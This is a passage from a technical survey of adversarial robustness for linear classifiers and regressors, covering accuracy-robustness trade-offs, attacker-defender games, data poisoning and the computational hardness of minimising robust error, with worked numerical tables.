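- **ℓ2 attacks.** The nearest allowed point lies on the line from the origin to μ, so μ − δ₀ is a shorter copy of μ. The best direction is the same as without an attacker, and the robust error is Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ).
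- **ℓ∞ attacks.** The attacker moves each mean towards zero by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε. The defender therefore shrinks each mean by ε and drops every feature whose mean is smaller than ε.
- **ℓ1 attacks.** The attacker lowers the largest means to a common level, so the defender caps the largest weights.

For example, let μ = (1, 0.3, 0.3), ε = 0.4 and σ = 0.5. Without an attacker, the best weight vector is μ, which gives an ordinary error of 1.5%.

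| Attack | Best weights | Their robust error | Robust error of μ | Their ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.63, 0.19, 0.19) | 8.5% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| ℓ1 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | 7.1% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| ℓ∞ | (0.6, 0, 0) | 11.5% | 16.0% | 2.3% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the defender uses only the first feature. The attacker can move the means of the other two from 0.3 to −0.1, so that they point to the wrong class on average. These features are useful on unaltered data, where dropping them raises the error by about half.

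A defender can also choose a compromise by training for a smaller budget than the attacker has.

| Training budget | Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| 0.3 or 0.4 | first feature only | 2.3% | 11.5% |

Varying the training budget from 0 to ε gives every worthwhile compromise between the two errors. For a fixed length of w, lowering the ordinary error means raising w·μ, and lowering the robust error means raising w·μ − ε‖w‖₁. Any weighted average of these two quantities has the form w·μ − t‖w‖₁ with t between 0 and ε, which is what the defender maximises when training with a budget of t.

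The right compromise depends on how often attacks occur. Of the two extremes in the table, the fully robust weights give fewer errors overall if the attacker alters more than about 15% of inputs.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the example, the same weights minimise both errors under the ℓ2 attack. This also requires equal variances and equally likely classes.

If the variances differ, the best weights against an ℓ2 attack are (V + κI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and κ grows with the budget. The defender acts as if every feature had extra noise of variance κ. Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05. Without an attacker, the two features are equally informative, and the best classifier uses both, with an error of 0.2%. But an ℓ2 attack of size 0.2 can easily reverse the second feature, because its mean is small, and this raises the classifier's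 error to 51%. The best robust classifier gives the second feature far less weight, which lowers the robust error to 4.9% but raises the ordinary error to 1.8%.

Dobriban and colleagues studied what happens when one class is more common than the other. Let a share π of examples be positive, let every feature have variance 1, and let q = ln((1 − π)/π). Without an attacker, the best classifier predicts the positive class when x·μ exceeds q/2. Under ℓ2 attacks with ε below ‖μ‖₂, the threshold becomes

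q/(2(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)).

The attack brings the class means closer together. This makes the features weaker evidence of the class, so the classifier relies more on which class is more common. In the paper's example, 20% of the data points are positive, ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, and the formulas give these errors.

| Threshold | Ordinary error | Robust error | Positives missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
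| 0.69, best without an attacker | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| 1.39, best under attack | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

Always predicting the negative class gives an error of 20% with or without an attack. Under attack, the ordinary classifier does worse than this and the robust classifier does slightly better. But the robust classifier misses almost two thirds of the rare class even without an attack. Its overall error doesn't show this high miss rate, which could be serious if the rare class is a disease.

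A more flexible model can't avoid this trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, including a neural network, some linear classifier with weights μ is at least as good on both errors. The proof starts from the region where a classifier makes mistakes on one class, which an attack enlarges by ε in every direction. Among regions with the same probability under a Gaussian with equal variances, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged. For ℓ∞ attacks on unequal classes, they show that shrinking each mean by ε and using a threshold of q/2 is best among linear classifiers, but not that it is best overall.

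With three classes, a tiny change in the class shares can abruptly change the best robust classifier. Dobriban and colleagues consider classes with means −1, 0 and 1 on a line, variance 1 and a budget of ε = 0.4, and classifiers that split the line at two thresholds. When the middle class makes up 42.00% of the data, the best robust classifier never predicts it, although it is the largest class. At 42.01%, the best classifier assigns everything from about −3.3 to 1.5 to the middle class. The jump occurs because the attacker can push any point out of an interval narrower than 2ε. Such an interval protects no examples of the middle class, so the defender should either widen it or remove it. The two classifiers in this example have nearly the same robust error, about 57%.

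### The trade-off in linear regression

Linear regression with Gaussian features has an exact trade-off curve too. Suppose the features have mean zero and the target is w₀·x plus independent Gaussian noise. Let s be the root-mean-square error of a predictor without an attack. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, gives the expected loss under ℓ2 attacks, which, in the scaling used here, is

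s² + 2√(2/π)·s·ε‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

This is the average of (|r| + ε‖w‖₂)², because the residual r is Gaussian and its average absolute value is √(2/π)·s.

If the features are independent with variance 1, then among weights of a given length, those in the direction of w₀ have the smallest s and therefore the smallest robust loss. So every point on the trade-off curve has weights a·w₀ for some a between 0 and 1. The table shows the curve for ‖w₀‖₂ = 1, noise with standard deviation 0.5 and ε = 0.5.

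| a | Ordinary squared loss | Robust squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.899 |
| 0.9 | 0.260 | 0.829 |
| 0.8 | 0.290 | 0.794 |
| 0.73 | 0.323 | 0.787 |

Shrinking the weights by a tenth lowers the robust loss by 0.07 and raises the ordinary loss by only 0.01, because the ordinary loss is flat near its minimum. The weights in the last row minimise the robust loss, so shrinking them further increases both losses.

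With noisy targets, the two losses conflict at every positive budget. Without noise, w₀ minimises both losses up to a budget of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Beyond that, the best robust weights shrink, and they are zero from √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 onwards. Unequal variances can lower the first limit a lot because, as in classification, the feature that varies little causes the conflict. For example, if w₀ gives equal weight to two features with variances 1 and 0.01, Sabelli's general formula gives a limit of about 0.11.

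### How much data robust training needs

A sample large enough for an accurate classifier may be far too small for a robust one. Dobriban and colleagues describe an earlier study in which ‖μ‖₂ is about √d and a single training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy, but not for robustness. For example, suppose there are 10,000 independent features with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, and the weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. With one training example, the ordinary error is about 0.004%, but an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.25 raises it to roughly 50%. With four examples, the error under the same attack is about 0.03%.

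Noise in the weights explains the difference. On unaltered data the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel, but an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit every weight regardless of its sign, so the errors add up. Weights estimated from one example have an average absolute value of about 4, although the true means are all 1.

Dobriban and colleagues prove a bound for halfspaces that doesn't assume Gaussian data. With probability at least 1 − exp(C(d − t²n)), where C is a constant, the robust error on n training examples is within t of the true robust error for every halfspace simultaneously. The number of examples therefore needs to grow in proportion to d/t². The attacker's budget doesn't appear in this bound. This is consistent with the example, because the bound must hold for the worst distribution, and ordinary classification is sometimes much easier than in that worst case.

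Two earlier studies of linear models concluded that extra training data may widen the gap between robust and ordinary performance. Dobriban and colleagues, who cite both studies, found in their own simulations that the result depends on the loss. They used ℓ∞ attacks on data with five features and equally likely classes. The gap stayed large as the sample grew when they used a linear loss (minus the margin) and weights of length at most 1, but it shrank with the hinge loss, whatever the attack budget.

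A classifier can have a wider gap between ordinary and robust error than another and still be better on both. Suppose five independent features have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.25. A classifier that uses only one feature has an ordinary error of 30.9% and a robust error of 40.1%. Using all five equally lowers these to 13.2% and 28.8%, while the gap grows from 9 to 16 percentage points.

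More training data substantially reduces ordinary accuracy when the perturbation budget ε exceeds the means. For the linear loss, Dobriban and colleagues show that the trained weights follow the ℓ∞ rule, with averages from the training data in place of the true means. The table gives an example with a single feature of mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5, and ε = 0.4. It averages over training samples and assumes that a classifier with zero weight always predicts the same class.

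| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.3% | 56.7% |
| 25 | 46.4% | 51.3% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% |

With little data, the average often exceeds 0.4 by chance, so the classifier uses the feature. With more data, the classifier drops the feature because it can't withstand the attack. This lowers the robust error, as intended, but the defender loses the only useful feature for unaltered inputs.

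### The path of training

Sabelli analyses how training with stochastic gradient descent progresses under ℓ2 attacks, for data from one or two Gaussian classes. Each step uses one new example and its exact worst perturbation. Individual runs are random, but as the number of features d grows, the robust loss approaches a fixed curve given by a system of differential equations. For runs with a fixed number of examples per feature, the deviation from this curve shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. The result covers logistic regression and least squares, under technical conditions.

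For least squares with a single Gaussian class, the average step is exactly a step of ridge regression whose learning rate and penalty change during training. Both depend on ‖w‖₂/s, with s as before. The table shows the learning rate and penalty for ε = 0.5.

| ‖w‖₂/s | Factor on the learning rate | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 0.06 |

The penalty is strong when the weights are small and the errors are large. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the steps become larger relative to the gradient of the ordinary loss.

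This makes the learning rate harder to choose. In ordinary least squares without noise, every residual is zero at the optimum, so the steps shrink to zero as the weights approach it, and any constant learning rate below a fixed limit keeps bringing the weights closer. Under attack, updates on individual examples still move the weights at the robust optimum. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards this optimum, even without noise in the targets.

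If the ratio ‖w‖₂/s converges during training, the weights approach a ridge regression solution in high dimensions. Sabelli's simulations support this assumption, but it has no general proof. As the learning rate goes to zero, the solution that training reaches approaches the best robust one. With a larger constant rate, the ordinary error and the length of the weights both stay above zero, so training never reaches w₀ at small budgets or the zero vector at large ones.

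Sabelli also compares two ways of adjusting the learning rate at each step. The Polyak step size brings the weights as close as possible to the robust optimum, and exact line search lowers the robust loss as much as possible. They perform similarly when the features have nearly equal variances. When the variances are very unequal and most of the remaining error lies in directions of low variance, line search takes much smaller steps, though a large attack budget reduces the difference. Both methods require the true weights and the feature distribution, so neither is usable as it stands.

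## Attack and defence as a game

The closed-form robust loss assumes that the defender commits to the weights first and the attacker then chooses the perturbations. In the opposite order, the attacker commits to the perturbations and the defender trains on the perturbed data. The player who moves second knows the other's choice, so the defender's loss is at least as high when the attacker moves second.

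The order makes no difference if the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

### Training against an attack on the previous model

A common way to train robust networks is to compute perturbations against the current model, train on the perturbed data and repeat. If each round of training runs to completion, the attacker and defender alternate best responses, with each new model trained against the attack on the previous one. For linear predictors, this procedure can fail even when the closed-form objective is easy to minimise.

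Balcan and colleagues proved this for a game with the hinge loss, a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂², no offset and an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Feature i has mean μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class, and the features are independent given the label. The attacker always uses the sign formula, −yε sign(w).

Suppose that μᵢ lies between 0 and ε and that the current weight on feature i is positive. The attack lowers the feature by ε in the positive class and raises it by ε in the negative class. The mean of the feature times the label therefore changes from μᵢ to μᵢ − ε, which is negative. The next weight then can't be positive, because replacing a positive weight v with zero would improve the objective:

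- On average, the feature adds v(μᵢ − ε) to the margin. The hinge loss is convex and the feature is independent of the others, so replacing its contribution with this average can't raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality).
- The average contribution is negative, so removing it raises every margin, which can't raise the loss either.
- The penalty on the weights falls.

By the same argument, a negative weight raises the attacked mean to μᵢ + ε, so the next weight can't be negative. The weight on such a feature therefore never keeps its sign from one round to the next.

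Take a single feature that always equals 0.3 times the label, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

| Round | Mean in the training data | New weight | Margin without an attack | Margin after a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 (no attack) | 3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −2 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.375 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −2 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

Rounds 1 and 2 then repeat forever. Every classifier fails against the next attack, and every second one also misclassifies the unaltered data. Minimising the closed-form loss avoids the cycle. The attacked margin is 0.3w − 0.5|w|, which is negative for every nonzero w, so the best weight is zero.

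The feature's weight is also zero at equilibrium. The attacker shifts the feature by 0.3, rather than the full 0.5, so that its mean is zero in both classes. The defender then can't benefit from giving the feature any weight, and the attacker can't gain by changing the shift because the weight is zero. Balcan and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists in their game, that all equilibria have the same weights, and that these weights are zero on every feature whose mean is no larger than ε. Minimising the closed-form loss gives the same weights. Alternating best responses would leave the equilibrium even if they started there, because the sign formula doesn't shift a feature with zero weight. The next classifier would train on the original mean of 0.3 and return to a weight of 3.

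The sign argument alone doesn't rule out convergence, since the weights could shrink to zero while they alternate. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature has a positive mean below ε/2 and a standard deviation of at most σ, where σ is at least 1. If M is the ℓ2 length of the vector of weak means, the weights never converge when

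p < 1 − ½(σ/M + λ/(2M²)) − (σ/2)√(2/λ).

This requires many weak features and a strong penalty. For example, with p = 0.7 and σ = 1, λ must exceed about 5.6. At λ = 8, the condition requires about 17,000 weak features with means of 0.1.

The failure also occurs well outside these conditions. One synthetic test used p = 0.7, about 2,000 weak features of mean 0.01 and a budget of 0.02. λ was only 0.01, which makes the right-hand side negative. Alternating training still produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Minimising the closed-form loss gave 70% accuracy on both, which is what the strong feature achieves alone.

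Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images whose pixels are not independent. With a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% for the closed-form loss and 20% for alternating training. At 96/255, the figures were about 50% and 0%, and at 128/255 both methods reached 0%.

These classifiers were trained with five gradient steps per round. With one step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 20. The order of moves explains this result, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. The first gradient step after each attack is a step on the closed-form loss itself, but every later step uses perturbations computed for weights that the defender has already changed.

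### Equilibria and randomised play

Neither player randomises in this equilibrium, and with a convex loss the defender never needs to. Suppose the defender draws the weights w at random, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw. For any perturbation, the loss at the average weights is at most the average loss over the draws, so a fixed predictor with the average weights does at least as well.

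The error count isn't convex, so this argument doesn't apply to it. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half the points have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −0.5, and the other predicts +1 only to the right of 0.5. Each has an error of 25% without an attack and 100% under attack.

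If the defender chooses between the two classifiers with equal probability, the robust error falls to 75%, because the attacker must move each negative example either left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier. If the attacker always moved them right, the defender could always use the left-hand classifier and lower the error to 50%. At equilibrium, the attacker therefore also chooses between left and right with equal probability.

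The example depends on restricting the defender to these two classifiers. A halfspace with zero weight and a positive offset always predicts +1, so its error is 50% with or without an attack. No classifier can do better under attack, because the attacker can move every positive example to 0. For the Gaussian classes of the previous section, the best linear classifier and the most harmful fixed shift are best replies to each other, so an equilibrium exists without randomising, even when the loss is the error count.

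Meunier and colleagues proved that when both players may randomise, the order of moves makes no difference to the value of the game, provided the loss meets two conditions. It must lie between 0 and a fixed bound, and it must be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that it never jumps upwards as the input leaves a point. The error count meets the second condition if a margin of zero counts as an error. Under these conditions the attacker has an optimal strategy. The defender can get as close as desired to the best possible value, but may have no strategy that reaches it. The hinge loss has no upper bound, so the theorem covers it only if the weights and inputs are bounded.

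Randomising helps the attacker only when the attacker moves first. If the attacker already knows the defender's distribution over classifiers, there is always a best reply that uses a fixed perturbation for each input. The defender must keep the classifier it draws secret until the attack is over. In the example, the robust error would return to 100% if the attacker could see which classifier was drawn.

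Pinot and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Randomization matters* (2020). As Balcan and colleagues describe it, no equilibrium exists when both players are deterministic. The results differ because Pinot and colleagues use a "regularised" attacker, which is penalised for changing inputs and so leaves an input alone if changing it wouldn't change the prediction. In the equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues, the attacker must keep shifting features that the defender ignores. If each shift carried even a tiny penalty, the attacker would stop, the defender would start using those features again, and the attacks would resume.

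A third kind of game fixes the classifier in advance. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, by Pal and Vidal, studies a game of this kind in which the decision boundary is flat near every input. The attacker adds a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε to each input, while the defender simultaneously adds a single shift v, also of length at most ε, to all inputs. The attacker wins on an input if its predicted label changes.

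At equilibrium, the attacker moves each input straight towards the boundary, and the defender picks a shift v at random from those that protect the most inputs. Because the classifier is linear, the two changes to the score add up, so the attacker's best direction doesn't depend on v. A defender who always uses the same one of the most protective shifts therefore does equally well.

This defence is weak for a single halfspace because adding v to every input only changes the offset by w·v, which protects one class and exposes the other. It can do more for a network because its gradient varies between inputs. Pal and Vidal trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of clothing images. Under the equilibrium attack, the defence raised accuracy from 53.3% to 71.2% on digits and from 47.4% to 67.4% on clothing. These figures are for linear approximations of the networks near each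 input, so they test the theory, not the networks' security.

### When the attacker has a goal of its own

Some people who alter their data want a particular prediction rather than the largest possible error. For example, someone may edit a health insurance form to get a lower premium. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other then responds in its own interest, so the game need not be zero-sum.

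Suppose the insurer commits to weights w and wants the prediction for person i to be yᵢ, while the person wants it to be zᵢ. The person chooses the reported features x̂ᵢ to minimise

(w·x̂ᵢ − zᵢ)² + γ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖₂²,

where γ sets the cost of misreporting and takes the place of a budget. The best reply moves xᵢ along w, and the resulting prediction is

(w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α), where α = ‖w‖₂²/γ.

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the person wants. Larger weights make misreporting more effective, so α grows and the prediction moves towards zᵢ. The insurer minimises the sum of squared differences between these predictions and the yᵢ.

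The resulting problem isn't convex. If one person has x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, and γ is 1, the prediction is w/(1 + w²). The best weight is 1, which gives a prediction of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. At w = 0.5 and w = 2, the prediction is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. As w grows beyond 2, the loss keeps rising and approaches 1.

A change of variables makes the predictions linear. Let

u = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and a = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

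Then ‖u‖₂² + a² = 1, so the pair (u, a) lies on a sphere of radius 1 in d + 1 dimensions, and the problem becomes

minimise Σᵢ ((√γ/2)u·xᵢ + (1 + a)zᵢ/2 − yᵢ)² over all (u, a) on the sphere.

This is least squares with one constraint. Every w corresponds to a point on the sphere, and the only point without a matching w is a = 1, which represents infinitely large weights. The method therefore assumes that some finite w is optimal. That assumption can fail when the two sides want the same thing. For example, if zᵢ = yᵢ for everyone, misreporting helps the insurer, and the loss can keep falling towards zero as the weights grow.

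A sphere isn't a convex set, but this problem has an exact convex dual. Write the loss as r·Hr + 2g·r + c, where r = (u, a), and rotate the coordinates so that H is diagonal with entries hⱼ. Adding λ(‖r‖₂² − 1) changes nothing on the sphere, so if every hⱼ + λ is positive, the loss there is at least

c − λ − Σⱼ gⱼ²/(hⱼ + λ).

The best such bound equals the minimum loss. Finding it is an SOCP:

maximise c − λ − Σⱼ sⱼ

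over λ and s₁, …, s_{d+1}, subject to

- sⱼ(hⱼ + λ) ≥ gⱼ² for every j
- sⱼ ≥ 0 and hⱼ + λ ≥ 0 for every j.

In the example, h is (1/4, 0), g is (−1/2, 0) and c is 1. Taking λ = 1/4 gives a bound of 1 − 1/4 − 1/2 = 0.25, which proves that no weight does better than w = 1.

Solvers for this game have become much faster. Bishop and colleagues (2020) first solved it exactly, by searching for the optimal loss and solving an SDP for each guess, which took about 30 SDPs in practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replaced the search with a single SDP that has the optimal loss as a variable, then reduced that SDP to an SOCP equivalent to the one above. They report that the SOCP was up to 20,000 times faster than the original search.

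Diagonalising H takes on the order of d³ operations, which is too slow when there are very many features. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the sphere to avoid this step. Its solvers only multiply the data matrix by vectors. In theory, they get within t of the minimum in time proportional to N/√t, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the data. The paper reports that they run orders of magnitude faster than the SOCP.

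All these methods find the same optimum. The harder practical problem is that the insurer may not know the inputs training requires, which are the desired prediction zᵢ of every person in the sample and the cost γ. The squared losses are also essential because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard in general.

### Altered training data

An attacker may also move before the defender, by altering the training data and leaving later inputs alone. This is known as data poisoning. If D′ is the altered dataset and w(D′) the weights that the defender learns from it, the attacker's problem is

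maximise the loss of w(D′) on clean data over all allowed D′, where w(D′) minimises the training loss on D′.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one of its constraints is an optimisation problem. The attack formula no longer solves it, because the formula assumes a fixed w, but here w depends on the attack. Each altered example also affects the predictions on all inputs, and its effect depends on the other alterations, so the problem doesn't split into a separate problem for each example. If the attacker can alter only some of the examples, choosing which ones adds a combinatorial problem.

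Even a single poisoned example can have an unexpected effect. Suppose the clean data are two copies of x = 1 with target 1, and the defender uses least squares without an offset, which gives a weight of 1. If the attacker adds one example with target −1 and any feature value v, the weight becomes (2 − v)/(2 + v²).

| Added value v | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4.45 | −0.11 |
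| 10 | −0.08 |
| 100 | −0.01 |

The most harmful value is about 4.45. A more extreme value does less damage, because a tiny negative weight is enough to fit it. For a fixed linear predictor, by contrast, an attacker never does more damage by using less than the whole budget.

Learning theorists mostly look for training methods whose error stays low whatever a poisoning attacker does, rather than computing the worst attack. They assume that the attacker controls only a share η of the data. In the *malicious noise* model, each example is clean with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the attacker may supply any input and label. In the stronger *nasty noise* model, the attacker sees the whole clean sample and chooses which share η of it to replace, so it can also remove the examples that would have helped the defender most. The error in both models is the ordinary error on clean data, so the guarantees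 don't cover perturbations after training.

Without assumptions about the clean data, no method can guarantee an error of θ if η exceeds θ/(1 + θ). For example, a target error of 1% allows just under 1% malicious noise. The fast methods known for this general case tolerate only about θ/d. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) compares methods that run in polynomial time under stronger assumptions. In the table, ρ is the smallest distance from a clean example to the true boundary. A log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, has a concave log-density.

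| Year | Assumptions about the clean data | Noise rate tolerated, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Distance at least ρ from the boundary | θρ√log(1/ρ) |
| 2017 | Standardised log-concave distribution | θ |
| 2020 | Distance at least ρ, mixture of log-concave distributions | ρ |
| 2025 (Shen) | As in 2020 | A constant |

Shen's method first uses a linear program to give each example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reweighted data don't vary too much in any direction. This limits how far the corrupted examples can jointly shift the solution. The method then minimises the hinge loss with these weights.

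The proof uses the fact that the gradient is zero at the optimum. Suppose the learned halfspace misclassifies some new example. Under the assumptions, many clean training examples have nearly the same margin as that example, so they also have positive hinge loss. Each pulls the weights towards the true halfspace with a force of at least ρ times its importance. If their combined pull exceeds the maximum pull of the corrupted examples, the gradient can't be zero, which is a contradiction.

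The constant in the theorem is 2⁻³², or about one corrupted example in four billion. With 100 features, a target error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires roughly 550 billion examples, of which about 130 may be corrupted. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, but notes that this approach can't get close to the natural limit of one half. These numbers are impractical, but the result matters because the tolerable noise no longer shrinks with the target error or with ρ.

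*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) proves a limit for the degree-2 reweighting method, using an attacker who adds "cloaked" points, and gives a family of stronger methods of degree 2t. Their noise tolerance includes a term with exponent 2t/(2t − 1), which falls from 2 at t = 1 towards 1 as t grows. The base of this term is small, so a lower exponent means more tolerance, but the base also shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Raising t therefore helps only up to a point, and the running time and amount of data needed grow exponentially with t. The limits and methods carry over from malicious to nasty noise, but the tolerable noise rate is lower by a constant factor.

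Most fast methods require continuous features, because their proofs assume that few inputs lie close to the boundary. Features that take only the values −1 and +1 can badly violate this assumption. With weights (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and uniformly random features, half of all inputs have a score of exactly zero. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method for such data. The method withstands nasty noise, and its error is at most a fixed power of η, plus θ. Earlier methods with this kind of guarantee took time exponential in a power of 1/θ, even when the attacker could change only labels.

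The method first finds the k most influential features by averaging the product of the label and each feature. Each product is −1 or +1, so corrupting a small share of the data can't move the average far. If these k features almost determine the label, a linear program finds their weights from a sample so small that it probably contains no corrupted example. Otherwise, the remaining weights are of similar size, and their combined effect on the score is close to Gaussian noise. The method then estimates the k large weights from a small sample, as in logistic regression, and fits the rest by removing outliers and minimising the hinge loss. It computes candidates for both cases and keeps the one with the lowest error on further data.

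For an attacker who changes only labels, the proof gives an error of order η^(1/25), plus θ. At η = 1%, η^(1/25) is 0.83, so the guarantee is worse than guessing. It falls to 0.1 only when η is 10⁻²⁵. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the exponent may be improvable.

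## Why minimising the number of robust errors is hard

Computing the robust error of a given halfspace requires one norm, plus one score for each example. Finding the halfspace with the lowest robust error is also tractable if some halfspace classifies every training example correctly under attack. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard in general, so defenders minimise a convex surrogate loss, which can produce a halfspace whose robust error is far above the minimum.

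Suppose nine examples have x = 1 and label +1, a tenth has x = 20 and label −1, the budget is 0.5 and the halfspace has no offset. Any positive weight classifies the first nine examples correctly under attack and misclassifies the tenth, so its robust error is 10%. But increasing the weight from zero raises the robust hinge loss on the tenth example by 20.5 per unit of weight and lowers the total loss on the other nine by at most 4.5 per unit. The average robust hinge loss is lowest at a weight of about −0.05, where the robust error is 90%.

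### Robust errors are small margins

The worst attack leaves a margin of y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*, so it succeeds exactly when

y(w·x + b)/‖w‖* ≤ ε.

The left side is the normalised margin, so the robust error is the share of examples whose normalised margin is at most ε. Minimising it is therefore the same as an older problem with no attacker, which is to find a halfspace that gives as many examples as possible a normalised margin above ε.

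The difficulty lies in deciding which examples to give up. If the defender knew which ones the best halfspace fails on, a convex program could find weights that withstand the attack on all the others. But there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to give up 50 examples out of 1,000. The choice can be written as a program with one yes-or-no variable zᵢ per example:

minimise z₁ + … + zₙ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − ε‖w‖* ≥ 1 − Kzᵢ for every example i,

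where K is a large constant. Integer programming solvers can handle small datasets in this form, but their worst-case running time is exponential.

### No shortcut without some slack

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi studied this problem in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020). "Agnostic" means they assume nothing about how the labels arise, and "proper" means the algorithm must output a halfspace. They scale the data so that every input has length at most 1 in the attacker's norm, and we write γ for the budget on this scale.

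For ℓ∞ attacks with γ = 0.5, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a robust error within a constant factor of the lowest, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The proof starts from a 1997 result that ordinary errors are hard to minimise in the same sense. It turns a hard dataset for that problem into one for robust errors in two steps:

- Give each example a new feature equal to its label.
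- Add many copies of an example with label +1 whose old features are all 1 and whose new feature is 0.

If the weights are scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, the attack lowers every margin by 0.5. The copies withstand it only if the old features have at least half the total weight. The new feature then has a weight of at most 0.5, so it adds at most 0.5 to the margin of an original example, and the attack cancels this. An original example can therefore withstand the attack only if the old features alone classify it correctly. Few robust errors on the new data thus mean few ordinary errors on the old data. Conversely, good weights for the old data remain good on the new data if they are scaled to add up to 0.5 and the new feature gets a weight of 0.5. This step works because the best weights in the hard datasets are never negative.

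### An algorithm that allows some slack

Diakonikolas and colleagues then relax the goal in two ways. The halfspace only has to withstand attacks of size (1 − ν)γ, and its robust error at that size may be up to 1 + δ times the lowest robust error any halfspace can achieve at size γ. With γ = ν = δ = 0.1, if the best halfspace has a robust error of 10% against attacks of size 0.1, the algorithm must find one with at most 11% against attacks of size 0.09. The bound also includes a small allowance for sampling error.

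Their algorithm uses an online learner such as the Perceptron, which updates its weights after each mistake. Here a mistake is an example with a normalised margin below (1 − ν)γ. If some halfspace gives every example in the sequence a normalised margin of at least γ, the learner makes at most M mistakes, however long the sequence is. The data may contain examples that no good halfspace can fit, so the algorithm has to guess which examples to show the learner:

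1. Run the learner on the examples collected so far (none at first) to get weights.
2. List all the training examples on which these weights make a mistake.
3. If the list is empty or a coin toss comes up heads, return the weights.
4. Otherwise, add a random example from the list to the collection and return to step 1.

Suppose the current weights make more than 1 + δ times as many errors as the best halfspace. Then the best halfspace classifies at least a share δ/(1 + δ) of the list with margin γ. The chance of continuing and picking one of these examples is at least δ/4. A run that picks only such examples makes at most M picks, because each pick is a mistake by the learner. A run therefore succeeds with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1). The full algorithm repeats the run until success is likely and keeps the best weights. For δ = 0.1 and M = 10, the lower bound on a run's chance of success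 is only about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷.

For known online learners, M is of order 1/(ν²γ²) for ℓ2 attacks and log(d)/(ν²γ²) for ℓ∞ attacks. If ν and δ are fixed, the running time is 2^(O(1/γ²)) times a polynomial in d for ℓ2, and d^(O(1/γ²)) for ℓ∞. The table shows these factors for 784 features with the constants in the exponents set to 1.

| γ | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
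| 0.25 | 65,536 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 0.1 | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁸⁹ |

Both running times are polynomial in d for any fixed γ, but neither is practical at small budgets. The number of examples needed grows only as 1/γ² for ℓ2 and log(d)/γ² for ℓ∞, so the amount of data isn't the obstacle.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks are harder

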